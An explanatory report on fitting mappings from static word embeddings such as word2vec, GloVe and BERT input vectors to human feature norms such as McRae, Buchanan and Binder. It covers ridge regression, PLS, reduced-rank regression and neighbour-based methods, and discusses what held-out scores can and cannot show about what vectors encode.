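# Mapping static word embeddings to human-interpretable properties: methods, misleading scores and the controls they need

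## Word vectors, human property ratings and the claim that connects them

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word in a computer model of language. An algorithm learns the vectors from large amounts of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. An embedding is static if each word has exactly one vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or loans. People can't read meaning directly from these numbers, so researchers have tried to translate them by fitting a function that predicts recognisable properties, such as "is an animal" or "has a smell", from a word's vector. When the function predicts a property well, they often conclude that the vectors encode it. This conclusion is less secure than it looks, for reasons that depend on where the vectors and the properties come from.

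### Learning a vector from a word's company

One of the two best-known methods is word2vec. Its skip-gram version slides a window along the text and takes each word in turn together with its neighbours. Every word has two vectors, an input vector $v$ for when it stands at the centre and an output vector $u$ for when it is a neighbour. Computing a probability over the whole vocabulary for each pair would be very slow, so Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, substituted an easier task, negative sampling. For each real pair of a word $w$ and a neighbour $c$, the program draws $k$ random words $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and adjusts the vectors to raise

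$$\log \sigma(u_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-u_{c_i} \cdot v_w)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the dot product $u \cdot v$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. Training with this formula pushes the dot product with the real neighbour up and the dot products with the random words down. On large corpora, two to five random words per pair are enough. "Raven" and "crow" both appear near "nest" and "feathers", so their vectors need large dot products with the same output vectors and end up close together.

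GloVe starts from a table of counts instead. Let $N_{ij}$ be the number of times word $j$ appears near word $i$ in the whole corpus. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, argued that ratios of such counts carry meaning better than the counts themselves. In their corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, it was close to 1. Their method picks word vectors $w$, context vectors $\tilde w$ and two bias terms to minimise

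$$\sum_{i,j} f(N_{ij})\,\big(w_i \cdot \tilde w_j + b_i + \tilde b_j - \log N_{ij}\big)^2$$

The weight $f$ is zero for pairs that never occur, rises with the count, and stays at 1 for counts of 100 or more. The dot product should match the logarithm of the count once the biases account for how common each word is, so the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" should have a dot product of about log 8.9 with the context vector for "solid". The training objective therefore favours a direction that separates solids from gases, which is some reason to expect that simple linear rules can recover properties from these vectors. But the counts measure how often writers put "solid" near "ice", which is related to whether ice is solid but not the same thing.

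Static vectors are still used alongside newer language models. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new GloVe vectors on recent text, partly because the 2014 set has no entry for "covid". The uses they list include interpretability research and settings where data or computing power is limited.

### Why the dimensions have no names

A GloVe or word2vec vector often has 300 coordinates, but the training objective doesn't determine what any one of them means. The objective depends on the vectors only through dot products between words and contexts. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) explain the consequence for skip-gram in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*. Multiplying every word vector by any invertible matrix $A$, and every context vector by the transposed inverse of $A$, leaves all the dot products unchanged. The new vectors fit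 the text exactly as well as the old ones, although each new coordinate may be a blend of all the old ones. With 300 dimensions, $A$ has 90,000 free entries. A penalty on long vectors narrows the choice to rotations, which can still mix all the coordinates.

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, make the same argument for GloVe and for latent semantic analysis, an older method that factorises a table of counts. They add that, as a result, two solutions that are equally good by the training objective can differ in the angles between words, and so in their scores on word similarity tests. One embedding may appear better than another partly because of which solution the software happened to return.

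Real word vectors do show patterns along single coordinates. The Stanford NLP Group, which distributes GloVe, points out trends that follow word frequency and are unlikely to have a linguistic origin. A linear rule still works after a change of coordinates if its weights change too. If one weighted sum of the coordinates gives "is an animal" in one solution, another weighted sum gives identical answers in any other solution, though a fitting method that restricts the weights may not find it as easily. Researchers therefore look for combinations of coordinates instead of interpreting single ones.

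### The input layer of BERT

Contextual language models compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word, but they too start from a fixed table of vectors. Google's BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list of 30,000. According to *BERT* (2018), the input vector for a token is the sum of three vectors: one for the token, one for the passage it belongs to and one for its position. Neighbouring words have no influence until the first attention layer, which starts to mix information between tokens. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) therefore treats the input layer, layer 0, as the uncontextualised baseline for the layers above it. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) likewise describes the lowest layer as one where a single vector conflates several meanings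 of a word. The input vector does vary with passage and position, but when both are fixed, each token has only one.

*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) took its BERT vectors from layer 0. Each vector has 768 numbers, and where BERT splits a word into pieces, the paper averaged the vectors of the pieces. Other "BERT vectors" in this literature are made differently. *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021) ran 1,000 Wikipedia sentences per word through the model and averaged the last-layer outputs. This also gives one vector per word, but attention has already shaped it, so a good score for it doesn't measure how well layer 0 would do.

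### Two tables

The data for a mapping fit into two tables with the same rows. Each row is a concept, meaning a word or a word sense. The table X holds the vectors and has n rows and d columns, one for each dimension of the embedding. The table Y holds the human judgements and has n rows and m columns, one for each property. A mapping is a function that takes a row of X and returns a guess at the same row of Y. Here is a toy case with invented numbers, where n is 4, d is 2 and m is 3:

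| Concept | X: dim. 1 | X: dim. 2 | Y: is an animal | Y: has wheels | Y: smell (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raven | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| spoon | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

In practice, Y comes from what psychologists call feature norms, datasets in which people list or rate the properties of many concepts. Studies in this field often use three of them, each known by its first author's name.

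The McRae norms, from 2005, cover 541 concrete nouns and 2,526 properties. Participants wrote down properties that define a thing. A brush, for example, "has bristles" and is "used on hair" (Chronis, Mahowald and Erk, 2023, *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*). The norms record how many people, out of 30, listed each property for each word. For "car", 18 wrote that it has four wheels and 9 that it is fast. A property counts only if at least five participants named it (*Feature2Vec*, 2019), so a true property can score zero because few people thought to mention it.

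Erin Buchanan and colleagues published a much larger set in 2019, with 4,436 concepts and 3,981 properties. It includes abstract words. About 70% of the concepts are nouns, and most of the rest are adjectives and verbs. The properties are single words reduced to their dictionary form, so "found in kitchens" becomes "found" and "kitchen". The number of columns depends on the processing. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite 3,981 properties, but the matrix they fitted has 11,443 columns. The Buchanan set also includes the McRae norms, so the two sets are not independent tests of a method.

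In 2016, Jeffrey Binder and colleagues instead fixed 65 dimensions in advance, choosing aspects of experience for which neuroscientists had described specialised processing in the brain, such as colour, taste, pain and social interaction. Online workers then rated 535 words on these dimensions from 0 to 6. "Dog" scores 5.4 for vision and 0.4 for cognition, while "love" scores 0.8 and 4.5. Researchers usually drop three dimensions that do not apply to some words (an adjective has no rating for "caused", for example), which leaves 62. They also tend to drop the duplicate entry for "used", which appears as both a verb and an adjective.

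| Dataset | Concepts | Properties | A cell holds | Cells above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 541 | 2,526 | number of people who listed the property | about 0.5% |
| Buchanan | 4,436 | 3,981 | share of people who listed it | about 0.4% |
| Binder | 535 | 65, usually 62 | average rating from 0 to 6 | all |

McRae and Buchanan are sparse tables. An average McRae noun has 13 properties and more than 2,500 zeros. Binder is dense, and even a low number in it records a human judgement. This difference matters a lot for scoring.

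In all three, the rows of X and Y match less neatly than the toy table suggests. McRae has separate entries for garden hose and the hose that people wear, but a static embedding has one vector for both, so any mapping must give them the same properties. Binder's raters saw an example sentence that showed which sense of an ambiguous word to judge, but the word's vector is not specific to that sense.

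### Testing on words the mapping has not seen

The mapping for the toy table could be a weighted sum of the two dimensions plus a constant, fitted on "raven", "car" and "spoon". For "is an animal", the fitted rule is 1.25 times the first dimension, minus 0.125, and it reproduces the three known values exactly. It would fit just as exactly if the spoon were labelled the animal, because the rule has three adjustable numbers and only three words to fit. Real datasets have the same problem. The McRae norms have 541 concepts and a BERT vector has 768 dimensions, so an unrestricted linear rule has enough adjustable numbers to reproduce almost any labels.

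The best test of the toy mapping is "dog", the word left out of the fitting. The mapping predicts 0.88 for "is an animal" (the true value is 1), 0.25 for "has wheels" (0) and 2.4 for smell (5). The first two are decent guesses and the third is poor. Accuracy on words not used for fitting is called the held-out score, and it can be far lower than the score on the fitted words. In one of the McRae experiments by Herasimchyk and colleagues, a flexible mapping scored 0.79 out of 1 on the fitted words and 0.24 on held-out words. A much more restricted mapping scored only 0.33 on the fitted words but 0.25 on held-out words, about the same as the flexible one.

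With so few concepts, the score from a single split into fitting and test words depends a lot on chance, so researchers usually cross-validate. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the concepts at random into ten parts, fit the mapping on nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. For McRae, each test part has about 54 words. Chersoni and colleagues used leave-one-out testing on the Binder ratings, scoring each of the 534 words with a new mapping fitted on the other 533.

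Cross-validation guards against memorised answers, but not completely. Chersoni and colleagues chose the complexity of their mapping on a random split of the same words that they later held out one by one. This lets some information through, though probably very little, since they chose only a single number. Sparse norms are a more basic problem because many properties have too few examples. In the McRae data, 67% of the properties belong to just one concept, so when that concept is in the test set, the mapping has no example of the property to learn from. Held-out words also usually have similar words in the training set, as when "raven" is held out but most of the other birds are not.

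### What "encode" can mean

This report examines the inference that if a mapping predicts a property on held-out words, the vectors encode that property. Ethayarajh states the premise behind such studies: if a simple linear model can learn to predict a linguistic property accurately, then "the representations implicitly encode this information to begin with". Chersoni and colleagues borrow the reasoning from neuroscience, where researchers fit mappings between brain scans and semantic features and take success as a sign that the brain encodes those features. They also ask which features each type of embedding encodes best, so the scores have to support comparisons as well. They report an objection by Vered Shwartz and Ido Dagan that a classifier trained on embeddings gives only indirect evidence of what is in them. Herasimchyk and colleagues reject the inference, arguing that accurate prediction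 does not show that the vectors contain the property.

Part of the disagreement lies in the word "encode", which has at least three senses.

In the weakest sense, a vector encodes a property if any method can recover the property from it. Almost every embedding meets this definition, because a lookup table can pair each vector with the correct value as long as no two concepts share a vector. Random vectors would work as well as word2vec, since each vector only has to identify its concept.

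A more demanding sense requires a simple rule that also works for new words. Serial numbers don't meet this requirement, because knowing the answers for 500 of them doesn't help with the next one. A held-out score can support a claim in this sense, but only for a certain kind of rule and a certain population of words. The score also doesn't show what the rule responds to. A rule that picks out animals will do well on "has eyes" and "breathes" too, even if nothing in the vector concerns eyes or breathing.

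In its strongest sense, the claim means that some system uses the property. For example, BERT's later layers might use an "animal" direction in the input vectors to fill in a missing word. A mapping fitted to the vectors cannot show this, however accurate it is, because the test does not involve the model. The property may be easy to predict from the vectors even if it has no effect on what the model does. To show that the model uses it, a researcher would have to alter that direction in the vectors and check whether the model's output changes.

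## How a mapping from vectors to properties is fitted

The toy rule for "is an animal" multiplied each coordinate of a word's vector by a weight, summed the results and added a constant. Most published mappings have this form or a similar one. They differ mainly in how they constrain the weights, which is necessary because a few hundred words are too few to determine several hundred weights for each property.

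To write the methods compactly, first subtract from every column of X and Y its average over the training words. The constant then disappears, and a linear mapping is

$$\hat Y = XW$$

where W has d rows and m columns, so each property has its own column of weights. Ordinary least squares chooses W to minimise $\|Y - XW\|^2$, the sum of all the squared errors in the table. The McRae norms have fewer words than BERT's input vectors have dimensions, so infinitely many choices of W fit the training table with next to no error, and they give different answers for a new word.

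### Ridge regression

Ridge regression settles the choice by charging for large weights. It minimises

$$\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

and the solution, which Arenas-García, Petersen and colleagues (2013), in *Kernel Multivariate Analysis Framework for Supervised Subspace Learning*, give for many properties at once, is

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives smaller weights. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), this adds a little bias but may greatly reduce variance. The predictions are then slightly off on average, but they may depend much less on which words were in the training set.

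Ridge regression shrinks the contributions of some directions more than others. Word vectors have main directions, along which the words differ a lot, and minor ones, along which they hardly differ. If $s_j$ measures the spread of the training words along direction j, ridge regression multiplies that direction's contribution to the fitted values by $s_j^2/(s_j^2+\lambda)$, as *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) shows. With λ = 1, a direction with spread 10 keeps 99% of its contribution, and one with spread 0.5 keeps 20%. A property that lines up with a main direction is therefore easier to fit than one that depends on a minor direction, even if both are perfectly linear functions of the vectors.

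### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) picks k directions one at a time and predicts only from the word vectors' projections onto them, rather than shrinking the weights directly. For a single property y, *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) gives the following procedure.

1. Compute $w = X^\top y$ and scale it to length 1. Of all directions of that length, this one gives the scores with the greatest covariance with the property.
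2. Give every training word its score along that direction, $t = Xw$.
3. Regress the property on the score, which yields one number, $q = (t \cdot y)/(t \cdot t)$.
4. Subtract from y the part that the score explains, $qt$. Subtract from each column of X the part that the score explains there too.
5. Return to step 1 with what remains, until there are k components.

With many properties, step 1 finds a direction u in the embedding space and a profile v across the properties, both of length 1, that maximize the covariance between $Xu$ and $Yv$. The profile might give high values to "has feathers", "has a beak" and "flies". One component then helps predict all three, and the prediction for "has a beak" combines the same k scores as the prediction for every other property.

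PLS components are not separate causes of a property. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki give a case with two coordinates that correlate at 0.5 and a property that equals the first coordinate plus noise. The second coordinate does not affect the property, but its covariance with the property is half that of the first coordinate, so the first PLS direction gives it half as much weight. The second component is needed only to correct this weighting. With more components, PLS approaches ordinary least squares, sometimes quickly. In simulations on Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's GloVe data, with 4,000 words and 300 dimensions, the agreement between the PLS and least-squares coefficients rose from about 0.69 with one component to at least 0.98 with ten.

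### Reduced-rank regression and a network with one hidden layer

Reduced-rank regression also uses k directions, but chooses them to minimise the squared error $\|Y - XM\|^2$ over all weight tables M of rank at most k. These are the tables that can be written as $M = AB$, where A is $d \times k$ and B is $k \times m$. A turns each vector into k scores, and B turns the scores into properties. For BERT vectors and the McRae norms, an unrestricted table has 1.9 million weights, while A and B together have about 82,000 when k = 25.

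The solution can be computed without a search. Singular value decomposition splits the table of ordinary least-squares predictions for the training words into a sum of patterns, each pairing a profile over the words with a profile over the properties. The solution keeps only the k strongest patterns. *On Reduced Rank Regression* (2026) derives this from Eckart and Young's 1936 theorem that no other table of rank k comes closer to the original.

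The kinship with PLS shows up when the squared covariance is taken apart:

$$\mathrm{cov}(Xu, Yv)^2 = \mathrm{corr}(Xu, Yv)^2 \cdot \mathrm{var}(Xu) \cdot \mathrm{var}(Yv)$$

PLS maximises the whole product, including the middle factor, how much the words vary along u. It therefore tends to favour the main directions of the embedding, much as ridge regression does. Reduced-rank regression, which Arenas-García and colleagues call orthonormalised PLS, leaves out that factor and chooses u only by how well the score predicts large variations in the properties.

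The other common mapping is a small neural network. For a word vector x, written as a row, it computes

$$\hat y = \tanh(xA + a)\,B + b$$

with k hidden units, where a and b are constants for the hidden units and the outputs. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Take it away, so that the hidden layer is linear, and the formula becomes $xAB$ plus a constant. The weights are again a product of a d-by-k table and a k-by-m table, and training the network to the lowest squared error is exactly reduced-rank regression. With tanh in place the network can bend, but not by much when the hidden values are small: tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, while tanh(1) is 0.76. Herasimchyk and colleagues use this argument to explain why PLS and the network usually score about the same.

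I would still call these methods related rather than equivalent. When there are fewer training words than dimensions, least squares can reproduce the training table, so reduced-rank regression reproduces the k strongest patterns in Y almost perfectly, whatever the vectors contain. Limiting the rank doesn't prevent this overfitting, but adding a ridge penalty can reduce it, an extension that *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) credits to Mukherjee and Zhu. PLS is partly protected because it favours the main directions, and the network is partly protected if its training is stopped early. According to *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), which analyses linear networks that map items to their properties, a network with a hidden layer learns the strongest patterns first. Stopping early therefore has an effect similar to lowering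 k.

The k hidden units don't have individual meanings either. In the linear version, an invertible matrix can mix them, just as it can mix the embedding coordinates, without changing any prediction.

### Ridge regression as a sum over training words

So far a prediction has been a weighted sum over the coordinates of a vector. One can write the same prediction as a weighted sum over the training words. The derivation takes two lines and starts from the fact that both sides of

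$$(X^\top X + \lambda I)\,X^\top = X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)$$

multiply out to $X^\top X X^\top + \lambda X^\top$. Multiply on the left by the inverse of the first bracket and on the right by the inverse of the last, as *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) does in its appendix, and the ridge solution becomes

$$W = X^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} Y, \qquad K = XX^\top$$

The table K has one row and one column for each training word, and each cell holds the dot product of two words' vectors, a measure of their similarity. For a new word x, the prediction is

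$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x \cdot x_i)\, c_i$$

where $c_i$ is row i of $(K + \lambda I)^{-1} Y$. Each training word contributes in proportion to its similarity to the new word. This is called the dual form. It is handy when there are fewer training items than dimensions, as *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) points out, because the matrix to invert is then the smaller one.

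The inverse matrix turns the training words' properties into the coefficients $c_i$ by adjusting for similarities among those words, so that ten bird words with nearly identical vectors don't count ten times as much as one. When λ is very large, this adjustment fades and $c_i$ is close to $y_i/\lambda$. Ridge regression then adds up the training words' properties, weighted by similarity.

The first PLS direction for a single property is proportional to $X^\top y$, so with one component, a new word's score is the similarity-weighted sum $\sum_i (x \cdot x_i)\, y_i$, up to a scale factor. Further components add corrections to this score. After k steps, the available directions are combinations of $X^\top y$, $X^\top K y$, $X^\top K^2 y$ and so on, up to $X^\top K^{k-1} y$. Multiplying y by K replaces each training word's value with a similarity-weighted sum of all the training words' values.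 PLS with many components therefore combines property values that have spread from word to word several times, adding or subtracting a fitted amount of each round.

### Methods that copy from neighbours

Psychologists arrived at the weighted sum without any regression. In 2012 Brendan Johns and Michael Jones proposed a model of how a person might infer the properties of an unfamiliar word from familiar words in similar contexts. Rosenfeld and Erk (2022), in *An analysis of property inference methods*, give its formula. The predicted value of property q for a new word e is

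$$\hat y_q(e) = \sum_{c} y_q(c)\, \cos(c, e)^{\gamma}$$

where the sum runs over the familiar words c, and the cosine is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. The exponent γ is the only thing to tune. Raising it reduces the influence of less similar words, until only the nearest neighbours count.

The toy table shows how close these methods are. Take only the raven (0.9, 0.1) and the car (0.1, 0.9) as training words, and skip the centring to keep the arithmetic short. The dot product of raven and car is 0.18, and each has a dot product of 0.82 with itself. The dog (0.8, 0.3) has dot products of 0.75 with the raven and 0.35 with the car. With λ = 0.18, the ridge calculation is

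$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.18 \\ 0.18 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 \\ 0.35 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 \\ 0.22 \end{pmatrix}$$

The dog is to receive 0.71 of the raven's properties and 0.22 of the car's. Since only the raven is an animal and only the car has wheels, these two numbers are also the predictions for those properties. Fitting weights on the two coordinates gives the same result: the weights for "is an animal" come out at 0.912 and −0.064, and 0.8 × 0.912 − 0.3 × 0.064 is again 0.71. Here are the other methods, with PLS run on each property separately:

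| Method | Is an animal | Has wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Johns and Jones, γ = 1 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Johns and Jones, γ = 5 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| PLS, one component | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| PLS, two components (here the same as least squares) | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| True value for dog | 1 | 0 |

One-component PLS multiplies the two dot products by 1.16. Adding the second component mainly lowers the prediction for wheels, because the raven shares part of the dog's resemblance to the car. None of this improves the prediction for smell. The dog's smell rating is 5, but ridge regression predicts 2.1 because it was fitted to words with lower ratings, such as raven (2) and car (3).

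Label propagation applies the weighted sum repeatedly until the values stop changing. It can also use words that have vectors but no property data, because properties can pass through them. For example, an unusual tool may not resemble any tool in the norms, but it may resemble another unlisted tool that resembles one in the norms. Rosenfeld and Erk test a version called modified adsorption, which links each word only to its nearest neighbours. It balances three aims: matching the word's known properties, if it has any; matching its neighbours' values; and keeping the word's values at zero when there is little evidence.

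### A comparison on four property datasets

Rosenfeld and Erk ran these methods on the same vectors, which they built from word counts in a two-word window and reduced to 500 dimensions. Two of their four datasets are feature norms, one for 491 of the McRae nouns and the other for the 446 Vinson–Vigliocco words for objects and events. The other two come from reference works. The General Inquirer sorts 8,488 words into 181 categories such as "political" or "negative". The WordNet set lists the more general categories of 4,161 nouns and verbs, so "lime" has the property "fruit".

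Each cell below holds two scores. The first, a rank correlation, measures how well the method orders a word's properties by strength. The second, mean average precision, is high if the properties that apply to a word rank above those that don't. The support-vector method (SVM) fits each property separately. It too predicts with a sum over training words, but it leaves out any word it fits closely enough.

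| Method | McRae | Vinson–Vigliocco | General Inquirer | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns and Jones | 0.114 / 0.327 | 0.232 / 0.357 | 0.229 / 0.504 | 0.130 / 0.457 |
| Linear PLS | 0.077 / 0.317 | 0.177 / 0.312 | 0.222 / 0.495 | 0.067 / 0.442 |
| PLS with cosines | 0.082 / 0.333 | 0.187 / 0.325 | 0.230 / 0.570 | 0.068 / 0.484 |
| Linear SVM | 0.077 / 0.293 | 0.151 / 0.267 | 0.228 / 0.579 | 0.068 / 0.496 |
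| Label propagation | 0.161 / 0.345 | 0.258 / 0.368 | 0.241 / 0.547 | 0.145 / 0.465 |

The Johns and Jones sum beats linear PLS in all eight comparisons, though some of the margins are small. All the methods have far higher average precision than a ranking of properties by how common they are. PLS improves everywhere when cosine replaces dot product as the similarity measure. Label propagation also beats this sum, and its strongest variants have the best rank correlation on all four datasets and the best precision on the two sets of norms.

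On the General Inquirer and WordNet sets, though, the SVM has the best precision, and PLS with cosines also beats the neighbour methods. (Rosenfeld and Erk write that the simple sum consistently outperforms the linear SVM, but their precision figures show the reverse here.) They attribute the difference to what a zero means in each dataset. Nobody listed "has a tail" for the tiger in the McRae norms, so the tiger has a zero there, and a regression treats this as evidence that tigers have no tails. In the General Inquirer and WordNet, a zero does mean that the word is not in the category. A regression can then learn from the words that lack a property as well as from those that have it, while the simple sum uses only the words that have it.

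This is plausible, but the datasets with true zeros are also about ten times larger, and more examples would help a method with many weights anyway. Rosenfeld and Erk also tried replacing every zero with a negative number to separate it further from small positive values. That usually raised precision, but it cut the score of linear PLS on the McRae norms from 0.317 to 0.156.

The Johns and Jones formula has one adjustable number and no weights on the coordinates, so it can't learn a direction for "green" or "has a smell". It only finds words with similar usage and pools their properties. If that is enough to match linear PLS on the feature norms, then a PLS score at this level is no evidence that the regression found anything more specific. The regression may still have done so, since two methods can reach the same average by getting different words right. The dual form doesn't settle the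 question either, because every ridge regression can be written as a sum over training words, including one that has found a real "green" direction.

Label propagation makes some errors because it pools the properties of neighbouring words. Its top ten properties for "lime" on the McRae norms include "is yellow" and "is red" but not "is green", because the words nearest to "lime" are other fruits. It also labels "dandelion" as both a fruit and a vegetable. Rosenfeld and Erk suggest that a linear SVM or PLS could instead pick up a "green" part of the "lime" vector. This is possible in principle, because a regression can give negative coefficients to fruits that aren't green and positive ones to green things of other kinds. Whether it learns to do this from a few hundred nouns needs to be tested.

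Another of their analyses gives some support for pooling. For each property, they measured how much the words that have it share other properties. Birds share many, while things "used by humans" are as varied as the trombone and the submarine. On the McRae norms, this overlap had a correlation of 0.75 with the precision of the best method, label propagation, on those words. This is weaker evidence about regressions, but it shows how much the prediction of a property can depend on what else its words have in common.

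### Choosing the number of components

PLS, reduced-rank regression and the network all need a value for k. If it's too low, distinct properties have to share the same few scores, and if it's too high, the mapping fits accidents of the training words. Herasimchyk and colleagues report how PLS scores at the value they consider best and at a higher one. The scores below are F1 for McRae and Buchanan and rank correlation for Binder. F1 here compares the ten highest predictions for each word with the properties in the norms.

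| Norms | k | Training score | Test score | Training squared error | Test squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| McRae | 300 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Buchanan | 80 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| Buchanan | 300 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 2.22 | 2.68 |
| Binder | 20 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Binder | 50 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

The two McRae rows show the restricted and flexible mappings from the earlier warning about training scores. The extra 275 components lower the test F1 by only 0.01 but raise the squared error on test words by almost 40%.

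On Buchanan, the best k depends on the measure. Using 300 components instead of 80 makes the squared error on test words slightly worse but raises F1 from 0.18 to 0.21. This can happen because F1 depends only on which ten properties rank highest, while squared error counts every cell in a table with 11,443 columns. Extra components may lift some of the right properties into the top ten while adding small errors everywhere else. Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that earlier studies, which often used values from 50 to 300, set k too high and overfitted. The squared error on Buchanan gives this some support, but 300 components work better than 80 for someone who only wants the right properties at the top of the list.

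Their choice of k also supports their claim that PLS and the network perform nearly identically. At k = 25 on McRae, the test F1 is 0.25 for PLS and 0.23 for the network. At k = 20 on Binder, the correlation is 0.74 for PLS and 0.71 for the network, although the network's squared error is about 15% higher (0.99 against 0.86). These differences are small compared with the gap between training and test scores that a badly chosen k can produce.

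The right number of components also depends on how many properties share them. For a single property, ratings of how pleasant English words are, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki found that the share of variance explained on held-out words barely changed after the second component, staying between 0.60 and 0.63. Their significance tests still detected some signal in the third and fourth components. A joint mapping to 2,526 McRae properties has many more patterns to cover.

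Because k affects the results, it should be chosen without using the test words. Herasimchyk and colleagues picked the value with the lowest error on the test folds, which makes their held-out scores slightly optimistic. Rosenfeld and Erk avoided this problem by setting aside one of the nine training parts for tuning, but the lowest value they tried for PLS was 25. That was also the best value for McRae in Herasimchyk and colleagues' study, which used different vectors, so PLS might have done a little better in Rosenfeld and Erk's comparison with fewer components.

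## What published mappings have predicted

Most of the cited studies on what word embeddings encode appeared between 2015 and 2022, but their vectors are still in use. Făgărășan, Vecchi and Clark (2015) used Google's word2vec vectors, trained on 100 billion words of news, in *From distributional semantics to feature norms*, and Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2025) tested the same vectors in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*. Researchers also keep finding uses for the mappings. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) uses the Binder properties to describe how word meanings change, and *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) tests how well vectors built from people's free associations predict ratings of German words.

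Researchers have mostly concluded from these studies that text conveys a word's category and its social and mental associations well, but conveys less about how the thing it names looks or feels. Whether the results support this depends on how comparable scores are across different words, properties and measures.

### Predicting a whole list of properties

Făgărășan and colleagues fitted PLS with 50 components to 400 of the McRae nouns and tested it on the remaining 138. For one measure, retrieval, they compared each test word's predicted property profile with the real profiles and checked whether the correct one was among the 20 closest. It was for 44% of the test words with Google's word2vec vectors and 50% with their best count-based vectors, compared with 3.7% for a random ranking. Even with the best vectors, the correct profile ranked first for only five of the 138 words.

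Their other measure, mean average precision, was 0.29 for word2vec and 0.37 for the best count-based vectors. It could not have come near 1, because almost a fifth of the properties did not belong to any training word, so the mapping gave them a weight of zero and ranked them last.

For "sparrow", the top five predictions from Făgărășan and colleagues' mapping were "a bird", "flies", "has feathers", "has a beak" and "has wings", all correct. For "jar", the nearest real profiles were those of the bucket, the strainer and the pot, and the mapping predicted "made of plastic" and "found in kitchens". "Found in kitchens" counts as an error because the norms don't list it for jars. The mapping placed "seaweed" near shrimp, perch and trout, and so wrongly predicted that it "swims". For "love", a word quite unlike the concrete nouns the mapping was fitted to, the top predictions were "an animal",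 "made of metal" and "is sharp".

They also predicted profiles for 485 nouns outside the norms and used them to estimate how similar pairs of nouns are. These estimates correlated at 0.71 with human judgements. The word2vec vectors themselves reached 0.75, so translating them into properties kept most of the information about similarity but added none.

### Categories, uses and appearances

An average over 2,526 properties can't show which kinds of property the mapping predicts well. Rubinstein and colleagues (2015) reported that word vectors were especially good at predicting taxonomic properties, which place a thing in a category ("is a bird"), and less good at predicting attributive ones, which describe it ("is yellow"). *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?* (Lucy and Gauthier, 2017) cites that result and makes a related comparison, of perceptual properties with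 taxonomic and functional ones.

They fitted a separate logistic regression for each property, which turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability, and added a ridge penalty. They formed their hypotheses on the McRae norms and tested them on a similar dataset, the CSLB norms from Cambridge. After exclusions, the CSLB set had 597 concepts and 775 properties that each applied to at least five of those concepts. They scored each classifier by F1, which is 100% when the classifier picks out exactly the concepts that have the property.

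With GloVe vectors trained on web pages, the median score for taxonomic and functional properties was 8 to 24 points higher than the median for perceptual properties (95% confidence interval). With word2vec, the interval was 7 to 21 points. With GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news, it was −1 to 16, so there may be no difference, and functional properties alone scored far below perceptual ones. Two of the three sets of vectors therefore support the contrast, and one of those two used the same algorithm as the exception but different training text.

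Encyclopedic properties, such as "is found on farms", had the lowest median with all three sets of vectors, although one might expect to learn such facts from text. Lucy and Gauthier left them out of the comparison because the group also contains plain attributes such as "is fresh". The classification of other properties is also uncertain. The CSLB norms class "is for football" as a function, while the McRae norms class a nearly identical property as encyclopedic.

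Scores also varied widely within each kind of property. With the web-trained GloVe vectors, "has whiskers" and "is juicy" scored above 50%, while "is triangular", "is chewy" and the taxonomic "is a vessel" scored below. The scores for GloVe and word2vec had a correlation of 0.83 across properties, so mostly the same properties were hard for both. Lucy and Gauthier offer two explanations for the low scores but could not separate them. Text may lack the information, or the norms may be missing some of the concepts that have the property, in which case no vectors would do well. They used leave-one-out testing to choose the penalty but describe no separate test words for the F1 scores, so some of the perfect scores may come from memorised concepts.

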